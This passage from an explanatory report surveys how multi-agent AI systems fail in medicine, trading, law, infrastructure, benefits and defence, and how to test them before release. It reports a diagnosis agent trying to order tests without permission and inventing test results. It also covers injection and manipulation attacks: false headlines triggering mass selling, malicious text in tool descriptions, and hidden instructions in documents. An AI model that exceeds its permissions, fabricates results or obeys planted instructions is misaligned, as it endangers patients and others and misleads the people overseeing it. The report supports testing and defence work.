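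The agent that ordered tests stopped too early in 7% of cases. The diagnosis agent tried to order tests in 14% of cases, though it had no permission to do so. It also invented test results in 14% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best team. The selection method may explain part of this, because Bedi and colleagues chose the test-ordering model using a score that rewards covering the recommended kinds of test with as few tests as possible.

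### Agreement without a second look

A doctor may see agreement among a panel of specialist agents as a second opinion. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined whether such agreement can be trusted in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They used an LLM judge to check six panel designs for ten kinds of failure across 14,400 cases.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
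| Agents repeat their first view instead of going back to the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent's answer contains no specialist reasoning for its role | 42.7% |
| The final step follows an agent because of its role | 28.8% |
| An agent states a fact or image finding that the case does not support | 16.6% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, the first agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer. In another case, two specialist agents agreed on an answer about a pelvic scan. The final step instead followed the agent titled "radiologist", even though the title gave it no extra evidence.

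The percentages are probably too high, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 judge-flagged failures they reviewed. Repetition is a weak warning sign because it occurs in nearly every case, whether the answer is right or wrong. The exact rates don't affect the finding that a doctor can't take a panel's agreement as a second opinion. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) likewise reports that agreement without real discussion is a dominant type of failure in two of the best-known panel designs.

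Planted errors have similar effects in medical and general-purpose systems. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (2025), several assistant agents recommended the same wrong treatment to a doctor agent. When instructed to respect the majority, the doctor agent consistently accepted their recommendation once more than three assistants agreed. A hospital should therefore not build a majority rule into its system.

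False information can also come from the supervising clinician. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) reports that a team of diagnostic agents had the right first choice in 60% of cases when a person suggested the correct group of diseases to the specialist agents. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell to between 40% and 48%, and repeated wrong suggestions lowered it further. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 25 cases.

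### A trial with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 patients from a Boston clinic. AMIE is a single agent, so the trial did not test handoffs between agents, but hospitals could use the trial's safeguards for a team of agents.

Up to five days before an urgent appointment, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. A physician watched live and had instructions to stop the chat if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became seriously distressed or asked to stop. After ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and reviewed all the data. The treating clinician received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel that had not seen AMIE's output used the patient's records to determine the final diagnosis.

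No physician had to stop a chat, though one had to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. With no stops in 100 chats, the upper bound on the stop rate is about 3% by the rule of three. The researchers switched to a faster underlying model after 50 chats, so if each version counts as a separate system, the bound for each is about 6%.

AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice matched it for 55. These figures may be somewhat too high because, for 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list beforehand.

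### Why errors are hard to count

Doctors often disagree about the right answer. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an agent system's answers about patients with a blood cancer with answers that experts had agreed on. The two sets of answers differed in 115 cases. In 39 of these, both answers were defensible, and in 11 the experts' answer was wrong. A hospital that counted every difference as a system error would considerably overstate the system's failure rate.

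Ordinary samples include too few patients with rare conditions. If one patient in 500 has had a severe reaction to penicillin, a random sample would need about 150,000 patients to include the 299 such cases needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 100. A hospital has to search its records for these patients instead.

The same problem arises for groups with few patients in the trial. People over 60 made more than half of the urgent visits to the Boston clinic, but about half of AMIE's patients were under 50. The trial excluded pregnant women, mental health complaints and patients whose main language was not English. About five participants were Asian. Even if AMIE made no errors with them, its error rate among Asian patients could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

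### Clinicians who defer to the system

Most designs rely on a clinician to catch the remaining errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

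| Radiologists | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An assessor would expect the inexperienced group, based on its normal accuracy, to miss about 20 of 100 wrong suggestions, but in the experiment it missed about 80. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the exact figures don't carry over to a working hospital.

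*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research finding that clinicians defer more when advice is hard to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice. A multi-agent system could make this worse, because a doctor would have to check several agents' opinions and their discussion. Zhu, Gu and colleagues therefore want doctors to see the evidence, votes and dissenting views behind a recommendation.

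Clinicians may also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and the others 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the AMIE trial, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to look at the output before the appointment. A hospital therefore can't use the score of a doctor or a system alone to predict how well the two will perform together.

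The doctors who benefit most from lists of possible diagnoses may also be the easiest to mislead. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, these lists helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased.

### Comparison with present care

None of these failures would justify rejecting a system that harms fewer patients than the care it replaces. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. British cancer meetings often spend less than two minutes on a patient, and MPost reports that missing information contributes to delays in 7% of cases. An agent that found missing scan reports in time could help many of these patients.

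Language models can also do well with real, unedited patient records. In a study of 76 emergency patients, a model given such records made the right diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, more often than the doctors it was compared with, according to ČT24's *AI předčila lidské lékaře, diagnózu v praxi určila mnohem lépe, ukázal výzkum*.

Similar error rates can still lead to different amounts of harm, however. In the blood cancer study, the agent system was wrong in 12.2% of answers and experts disagreed with one another in 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements.

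A hospital also has to count the errors a system causes separately from those it prevents. Suppose ten patients in 1,000 now receive a wrong prescription, and a system would prevent six of these errors but cause three new ones. The total would fall from ten to seven, but care would become more dangerous if the six were slightly wrong doses and the three were missed penicillin allergies.

### What a hospital would need before use

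Whatever medical device rules require, a hospital would need evidence about the complete system, with its own patients and staff:

- Results on consecutive past patients, including those with nothing seriously wrong, with the number of patients and errors in each important group.
- A comparison with the best single model, any conventional method and present care on the same cases, with errors sorted by severity.
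- Tests with planted faults at every handoff, such as a false allergy, another patient's result, a tenfold dose or a missing test. Assessors should check what the agents entered in the records as well as the final answer.
- A test in which the hospital's own clinicians work at their normal pace and some of the advice is wrong. It should measure how many read the advice, how many wrong recommendations they catch and how many right ones they reject.
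- A silent trial on current patients, in which the system produces recommendations but clinicians don't see them. This keeps the system from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it, and it has to last until those diagnoses are reasonably certain.
- A small supervised trial with fixed versions of every model, stopping rules set in advance and a planned pause to review the first cases.

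## What do these failures cost in finance, infrastructure, law and defence?

When a team of medical agents fails, it usually harms one patient at a time. But in a financial market, agents with different owners can affect one another without exchanging messages, because a sale by one lowers the price for all the others. A bank can therefore test its own agents thoroughly and still not know how they will behave alongside agents from other owners.

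Finance also suits experiments because researchers can give a simulated share a true value and measure how far agents push the price away from it. Lawyers and military commanders often have no such value to compare a decision with.

### What agents do in finance today

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report. The report describes banks as quick to use AI for credit risk, fraud detection and document processing, but more cautious about using it for core decisions. Insurers increasingly use AI to handle claims and assess risks. Much of the AI in use is older machine learning rather than language model agents.

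*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Shopping agents mostly recommend purchases, and people still make the payments. Breeden's letter to Parliament three months earlier, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), said that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would threaten the financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly. Neither text describes a market loss caused by AI agents.

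Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents are allowed to place an order or approve a loan, so it doesn't contradict Breeden.

### How trading agents react to false news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested what happens when many trading agents read the same false report. They first gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 300 shares in each of 108 market situations. In half of these, the model saw an unsourced headline claiming that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

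The researchers also tested the models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cost it $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when they read a version of the release that named a different company.

In 2013, hackers posted a false report about Barack Obama from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and US shares lost $136 billion within minutes. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when it read the original tweet, and most of its other answers named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead of Obama's name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently memorised this hoax rather than learned to doubt such reports. A tester who uses only famous hoaxes will therefore overestimate how well a model detects false reports.

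### From one headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Programmed traders steadied the market by buying whenever the price fell below $100. Each agent decided once every four minutes, roughly the time a decision takes in TradingAgents, a widely used academic system of analyst, risk and trader agents.

Without agents in the market, a fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs. The share rose to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300.

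The speed of the selling mattered more than the number of shares. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them. When a single seller spread a sale of that size over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. When the agents sold after the headline, each placing a single order and all within about four minutes, the price fell by 9.6%.

The researchers tested three controls against three shocks: this headline, the ten-minute sale, and a larger, faster sale modelled on the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. The table gives the average deepest fall in price.

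| Market | False headline | Ten-minute sale | Larger, faster sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents act on news only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on each agent's holding and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

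A second source prevents a crash only if it is independent of the first. When a copied report convinced a random quarter of the 800 agents, the headline still caused a crash in at least 80% of runs. Checking who published a report might not help, since the hoaxes came through a hacked news account, accounts that looked verified and a press release service.

The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading. Many investors use a stop-loss instead, which sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. When every simulated agent had a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half, because each wave of sales triggered the next. A control that protects one investor can therefore endanger a market where everyone uses it, and testing a single agent would not reveal this.

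Exchanges' existing safeguards didn't help with the headline. US exchanges pause trading when a large company's share price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. This rule never paused trading in 300 simulated runs because the agents' orders arrived over several minutes and pulled the average down too. With faster models, which let agents decide every minute instead of every four, the larger sale lowered the price by 35.9% instead of 17.3%.

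An automatic freeze also has a drawback, because agents' ordinary trades can trigger it. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms and still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

The simulation shows how a crash could happen, but not how likely one is. The simulated share was thinly traded, and in most runs every agent used the same model and made a decision every four minutes. When the agents' intervals varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is about 1% of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share on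 the same model's decisions.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, fairly describes crashes of this kind as "mechanistically plausible". A more practical finding, from a survey cited by Wang and Saxena, is that 72% of US banks lack kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

### Why mixing models may not prevent a crash

If every firm used a different model, their mistakes might cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven models from four companies the same 64 trading situations. They split each trade into the model's normal reaction to the gap between a share's price and its value, and a residual, which was everything else, such as a reaction to recent trends or to analysts' opinions.

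As with votes among similar agents, adding traders can't average out the shared part of their residuals. In this experiment, a single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, of which the shared part accounted for 0.010. Averaging even an unlimited number of such traders would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones (0.021/0.010).

Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. This fits the earlier finding that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent.

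Similarity among traders can help a market when the shared information is true. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues used copies of one language model to replace traders who bought and sold at random. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to the share's true value.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's context in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was a language model, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

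The false comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect may come from agents obeying the comments rather than believing them. Each market contained copies of a single model, and the researchers ran each condition only three times. The experiment is good evidence that shared false information can reverse the benefit of capable traders, but weaker evidence that a better model makes a market riskier.

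Wang and Saxena's simulation included markets with equal numbers of the three models. In these mixed markets, the headline still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents, the same as with DeepSeek alone. Mixing helped more in the larger sale, where the price fall shrank from 17.3% to 12.8%, since Luna didn't sell just because prices were falling. Using models from different companies therefore reduced the damage only where the models behaved differently.

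The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents cause herding. Breeden suggests the simulations could also be used to test market-wide circuit breakers.

### Credit, claims and payments

Errors in lending and insurance do less damage per case but can affect the same people repeatedly. The Financial Stability Board reports that smaller lenders in some countries develop credit scoring tools with outside AI companies. If several lenders use the same tool and it wrongly marks an applicant as a bad risk, all of them may refuse her. Each lender would see only its own decision, so none would know that she had been refused repeatedly.

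Claims can also pass between agents with opposing goals. Ross and colleagues describe how this might happen in American medical billing, but did not test it. A hospital's agents look for the billing codes that pay the most, and an insurer's agents look for reasons to refuse payment. If each side adapts to the other, bills and refusals could both increase, even though each agent performs well on its employer's measures. A patient with an ordinary bill might then have to fight a refusal meant for inflated ones.

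Payments have stronger safeguards. Wang and Saxena note that transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply to every payer, human or agent, so an agent that accepts a false invoice still faces controls that persuasion can't override. For Breeden, the main open questions are how customers give agents permission to make several payments and who bears the loss when a payment is wrong. An insurer that adds a payout agent to its claims system can keep its existing payment limits, which costs little and works even when the agents are wrong.

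### Infrastructure: when repairs spread the fault

Operators of telephone networks, cloud services and power grids can use agents to detect a fault, find its cause and repair it. The most serious danger is a repair based on a mistaken understanding of the system's condition, because the agents can carry it out before an engineer has read the first alarm.

In a hypothetical example, a monitoring agent reports that a mobile phone mast has failed, although only its sensor is broken. A diagnosis agent recommends moving the mast's calls to neighbouring masts, and a repair agent does so. The extra load slows one of those masts and triggers another alarm. The monitoring agent reports a second fault, and the agents move calls again.

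These three agents pass messages in a chain, so no message can carry an error back to the agent that made it. But the repair agent's actions change the phone network, and so change what the monitoring agent reads next, which creates a loop. An assessor who diagrams only the agents and their messages will miss this loop and may wrongly conclude that an error can pass through the system only once.

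The controls that worked in the simulated market have equivalents here. Ordinary software could limit how much traffic agents may move within ten minutes and freeze further changes if alarms increase after a repair. Wang and Saxena recommend that both kinds of control act without waiting for a language model's answer. Engineers would still have to find the right threshold for their own network, because a freeze during a real emergency could delay a needed repair.

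Cloud services are also vulnerable because the agents that maintain them may need permission to run code. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which attackers got multi-agent frameworks to run harmful code in 58% to 90% of trials. Those frameworks used GPT-4o, so the rates may differ with current models. Running the code in an isolated environment limits the damage whichever model the agents use.

In 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations at once. The cause was conventional software rather than a team of agents. But Breeden expects AI to uncover many more security flaws, which banks, energy companies and telecommunications operators will have to repair quickly. Each repair can cause an outage, and she wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before. If those organisations also use similar agents to install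 the repairs, the agents may all miss the same defect.

### Law: plausible answers and missing authorities

Legal work is easy to divide among agents. One searches for relevant laws and cases, another drafts an argument, and a third reviews it. The most serious failure occurs when the drafting agent relies on a false authority, such as an invented court decision, and the reviewing agent accepts it.

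Single models often produce such errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 expert-reviewed questions. The best model on multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of them correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or didn't exist.

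Answers that addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct, with a rank correlation of −0.46 between relevance and correctness. A reviewing agent that checks whether a draft answers the client's question could therefore favour the less correct drafts.

If each citation has an even chance of being right and the errors are independent, a draft with four citations has a one in 16 chance of containing no false ones. Manrique and colleagues tested the models without internet access, so a system with access to legal databases should do better. But according to an evaluation that Wang and Saxena cite, commercial legal research tools that search such databases still gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

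Courts have already punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases invented by a chatbot. These documented losses involved a chatbot rather than a team of agents. A team that stores old briefs for reuse could spread the damage further, because one false citation could appear in later cases for other clients. Wang and Saxena also warn that a legal agent must read many documents written by the opposing side, which could hide instructions in them.

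Software can easily check whether a cited law or decision exists before a document leaves the firm. A lawyer still has to decide whether the citation supports the argument, which takes longer and may use up much of the time the agents saved.

### Digital forensics

An unsupported assumption can do as much harm as an invented case. In Trivedi's forensic study, cited by Becker and colleagues, most models accepted an examiner's assumption that Windows 10 doesn't, by default, update the timestamps that record when someone last opened a file.

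In a criminal case, such a timestamp could help decide whether a suspect ever opened a file. Suppose one agent interprets the timestamps, a second reviews the interpretation and a third writes the report for the court. If the reviewer checks only whether the conclusion follows from one examiner's assumption, the report will present that assumption as a finding that two agents confirmed. The defence might need its own expert to discover that nobody had checked the computer's settings.

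A better test would plant a false or unsupported premise and count how often the reviewing agent objects to the premise itself. It would also include sound premises, because an agent that objects to everything would otherwise pass, yet be useless to an investigator. Becker and colleagues cite the study only as evidence about single models' responses, so its result doesn't show how often a team of agents would make this mistake.

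### Benefit decisions and other public services

Public bodies already use AI in legal work. Manrique and colleagues report that about a third of 3,152 judicial employees surveyed in Colombia had used AI, most commonly ChatGPT. Colombia's Constitutional Court has a system called PretorIA for processing human rights cases. Neither example shows several agents making decisions together.

In an earlier study, Manrique and colleagues tested models on law exam questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico. The models did worst in criminal and administrative law, the fields in which people most often face the state. Administrative law also governs many decisions about benefits.

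Suppose a benefits office uses one agent to match claimants with income records, another to calculate payments and a third to write letters. The first agent attributes someone else's wages to a claimant with the same name. The second does the arithmetic correctly, but because the income is wrong, it calculates that the office has overpaid her. The third sends her a clear and polite letter demanding the money.

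A benefits claimant may not know that the office matched her with someone else's record, or that she can ask to see it. If she pays in instalments for fear of losing her benefits, the office will record a successful recovery. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of the error rate. An assessor would need to check a random sample of decisions, including undisputed ones, against the original documents.

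The office could repay the money later, but that wouldn't undo an eviction or months of hardship. A safer system would send each claimant the record it used and let her dispute it before the office stops or reduces a payment. Caseworkers would also need a way to find everyone affected by the same mistaken match.

### Defence

A team of agents could summarise reports from sensors and analysts, assess what an adversary intends and present a commander with possible responses. The most dangerous failure would be false consensus about an attack. The commander might see three agents agree and not realise that all three had relied on one faulty radar report.

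Adversaries also have good reason to plant false reports, so Yan and colleagues' experiment with a deceptive witness is closer to military use than most tests of accidental errors. Its short stories about moved objects are too simple to estimate how much accuracy would drop in military intelligence work, but the sharp fall in correct answers is a reason to test systems with deliberate deception.

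Two opposing sides can form a loop much like the one in the market. If each side's agents interpret the other's precautions as preparation for an attack, every new precaution seems to confirm the danger. This could be more likely if both sides use similar models, which may overreact to the same signals. A country that tests its agents only against a passive opponent would miss this.

Several years ago, researchers began simulating crises with language models acting as governments. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in those early studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. A current simulation can show whether agents recommend force more often than human experts do, and whether a small change in wording reverses their advice. It can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows the right decision in an invented crisis.

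Armed forces keep many of their tests and failures secret. If the public knows of no accident involving a team of agents, that is weak evidence that none has happened.

### The domains compared

The table describes a typical serious failure in each domain using the five properties that determine how high the stakes are. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Domain | Severity | Reversibility | Time to notice | Checkability | Reach |
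|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Injury or death | Often permanent | Minutes to years | Partial; doctors can disagree | One patient, or many if a flaw repeats |
| Trading | Heavy financial loss | The price may recover, but sales usually stand | Minutes | Good for prices, poor for true value | Everyone trading the share |
| Credit, claims and payments | Lost money or a refused loan | Usually reversible with effort | Days to years | Good if records are accurate | All customers with similar cases |
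| Infrastructure | Loss of essential services, sometimes injury | Service can return; some harm is permanent | Seconds to hours | Good for whether service works, harder for the cause | A region, or all users of one supplier |
| Law and forensics | A lost case or wrongful conviction | Appeals can help; lost years cannot be returned | Weeks to years | Good for whether a source exists, slow for its meaning | One client, or later cases that copy the error |
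| Benefits | Debt, hunger or eviction | Money can be repaid; hardship cannot be undone | Weeks to years | Good, but claimants may not see the records | Everyone affected by the same rule or mistake |
| Defence | Possibly mass death | Permanent | Possibly too late to act | Poor for an adversary's intentions | Whole populations |

None of the real losses described in these four fields came from a multi-agent language model system. Hoaxes moved share prices before such agents traded, a conventional software update caused the CrowdStrike outage, and courts punished lawyers for using chatbots carelessly. The trading losses attributed to agents are simulated. The entries for infrastructure, benefits and defence are inferred from how such systems would work rather than from counts of their failures, though uncounted failures may have occurred.

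What assessors should test first depends on the domain. In trading and infrastructure, where harm happens quickly, they should check that software can stop the agents without waiting for a model. In law and forensics, where a conclusion may rest on a false source, they should plant a false source and see whether anyone traces it. Benefit offices need random checks of undisputed decisions. In defence, commanders need to know how many independent reports support a recommendation, because the number of agents that agree with it can be much larger.

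## How is a whole system tested before release?

Testers begin in simulation, where a failure harms nobody, and expose people to the system only as the evidence about it grows. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simulation, a sandbox, a small pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. Before the first stage, someone has to define the system's boundary and list its hazards. Where people already do the work, testers can add a silent run before the pilot, in which the system handles live cases but staff don't see its output.

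Each stage also checks the ones before it. If a system made no errors in simulation and makes ten in the sandbox, testers need to explain the difference before they continue.

### Boundary and intended use

Testers first write down what the system includes and what it may do. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, call this description an operational envelope. It defines which actions an agent may take, which subjects it may deal with, which rules it must never break, which regulations apply, and how much it may do without approval. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction and file a report with the authorities, but it may not approve a loan or tell the customer about the report.

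A whole-system test has to include the software framework that connects the agents. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs the same tests on complete systems and records each agent's messages separately. The researchers built the same designs in three frameworks, each with three inexpensive models. In a travel-planning test where one agent attacked another, Gemini-3.0-Flash resisted 60% of attacks in LangGraph and 94% in LlamaIndex. Overall, changing the framework affected results about as much as changing the model, so an organisation that tests its agents in one framework and releases them in another has not tested the system it releases.

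Defining the system's boundary takes little more than meetings, but it can reveal that nobody has agreed on what the system is for. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues explain that many agent projects never leave the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Organisations usually respond by narrowing what the system may do. Testing should not start until they have a list of the system's possible actions.

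### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis asks what harm the system could do and how. The 2025 guide suggests breaking a typical job into steps, marking where one agent depends on another, and looking for single points of failure, where only one agent can do something essential. It is also useful to work backwards from each harm. For the food claim, part of the result might look like this:

| Harm | How it could happen | Barrier | Test |
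|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer rejects a valid claim | The intake agent misreads the date, and every later agent relies on it | The handler compares the record with the form | Plant a wrong date |
| The insurer pays twice | The network resends a record, and the payout agent handles it as new | The payment software refuses a second payment for the same claim number | Send one record twice |
| A customer sees another customer's data | One agent handles both claims in the same context | Each claim has its own context | Run two similar claims together and search every message |

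This work takes a few days and involves people who know the job, including handlers who have seen how claims go wrong today. It can expose a missing barrier before anyone pays for a test run. If a severe harm is prevented only because one agent usually gets it right, the developer should add a barrier before going further. The analysis will miss any hazard that nobody thinks of, so testers should add to the list whenever a later stage reveals a new one.

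### Simulation

In a simulation, software stands in for the outside world, but the agents have the same models, instructions and memory as in the planned release. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more. Testers can also reword an agent's instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour depends on small details.

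Simulation is good at finding faults in how agents take turns. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which four agents make a short video. The director agent had to speak twice in a row, once to produce the video and once to end the job. A setting in the framework prevented any agent from doing that, so the system kept looping after the video was finished. Developers of such programs tend to write only one or two test cases for the main function, so they can easily miss these faults.

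The main costs are building the simulated world and paying for model calls. The results may be too optimistic, because the world contains only the problems its builders put there. To allow for this, the 2025 guide proposes multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when testers trust the simulation less. With a factor of 3, a rate of 1% becomes 3%. Testers have to choose the factor by judgement. If they see no failures, they should multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead, since three times zero is still zero. The system should not advance if the adjusted rate exceeds the limit, a run never ends, or any agent takes a forbidden action.

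### A sandbox with real tools

A sandbox lets agents use the real tools on copies of real data but blocks their access to customers and live databases. Testing in a sandbox can reveal problems that don't appear with simulated tools, such as a database that returns dates in American order or two agents that overwrite the same file. It costs more than simulation because someone has to copy the databases, remove personal details and set up test accounts. Testers should stop the test at once if an agent reaches a live system or uses a permission it shouldn't have.

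The sandbox is also a good place for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. They can give two agents conflicting goals, withhold a fact from one of them, replace an agent with a faulty one, or attack the system's tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) cites a test in which malicious text hidden in tool descriptions succeeded against the most susceptible agent in 72.8% of attempts. Reid and colleagues recommend making the red team independent of the developers, or rewarding it for finding real problems, because a developer with a deadline has little reason to look for them.

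### Operational fault tests

Even agents that make no mistakes have to cope with slow networks and broken services. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing these faults wherever agents exchange work, look up information, store memory or use tools. The table shows how this applies to the food claim.

| Fault | How testers create it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing agent | Switch off the coverage agent | The claim waits or goes to a handler; no other agent guesses whether the policy applies |
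| Delayed tool result | Make the weather archive answer after the deadline | The system retries a fixed number of times, then refers the claim |
| Contradictory tool results | Make the archive report a storm and the electricity company report no power cut | The handler receives both results |
| Corrupted memory | Replace the stored policy rules with last year's | The system notices the old version and reloads the rules |
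| Malformed message | Remove the date from the record | Software returns the record to the intake agent |

The fallback for a missing agent needs its own test, because a fallback rule led to the only voting failure in the experiment with nine chemicals.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these fault experiments, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. It compares runs with and without a fault in the messages between agents. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. That figure is high partly because a run with the right final answer could still count as a failure if the evidence for the answer was lost during the run.

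Some failures were silent, meaning the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent. When a message with the evidence for the final decision never arrived or missed its deadline, none of the failures were silent. Testers who only block whole messages will therefore miss the faults that are hardest to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of single agents, draws a similar distinction between faults that produce an error message and faults that don't.

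In one of Zhou and colleagues' designs, the agent that made the final decision also received the evidence directly from the agent that gathered it. This design succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for a chain and a hierarchy. The direct route always carried an undamaged copy, so the experiment shows the benefit of a backup that the fault doesn't reach. Agents could also recover by looking again. In one set of 110 runs that lost a tool result, agents obtained a later result in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later result failed.

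For each fault, testers should record three things:

- Containment: whether the fault affected later agents, the stored memory or the final decision.
- Time to detection: how many steps or minutes passed before the system or a person noticed. If nobody noticed, the record should say so.
- Recovery: whether the system reached the right result and left its records correct. A retry that pays the customer twice is not a recovery.

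The test has to run to the end of the job, because a warning or a retry doesn't prove that the system recovered. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) followed agents after hardware faults had corrupted their output. Depending on the model, the agents still completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls. Telling an agent to reflect on its mistakes may not help. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent designed to reflect coped worse with combined faults than a simpler agent.

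Testers also have to confirm that the fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the researchers planned to remove a tool, but the agent tried to use it in only 71% of trials. Counting the other trials as successes would have made the agent look more robust than it was.

Software can do some of this testing. AgentCheck changes one tool result and keeps the rest the same, so a tester can attribute a change in behaviour to that result. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that disturbs messages, model calls and tool calls and records matching runs. The tool doesn't yet support memory faults, and people have to compare the runs themselves.

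### Testing the reviewers

If a handler has to approve each recommendation, the handler is part of the system and needs testing too. Reid and colleagues propose adding known errors to the handlers' queue and counting how many the handlers catch. The errors can be invented or taken from old cases that nearly went wrong. For old cases, experts first take as much time as they need to establish the right answer, and testers then compare it with what handlers decide at their normal pace.

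The reviewers' workload has to be realistic, because people who must approve a long series of requests gradually stop examining them. Testers can increase the number of cases per hour until the detection rate falls, then set the workload limit below that point. If the agents later exceed that limit, the organisation has to slow them down or add reviewers.

In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so an insurer shouldn't assume that its handlers will catch nearly every error.

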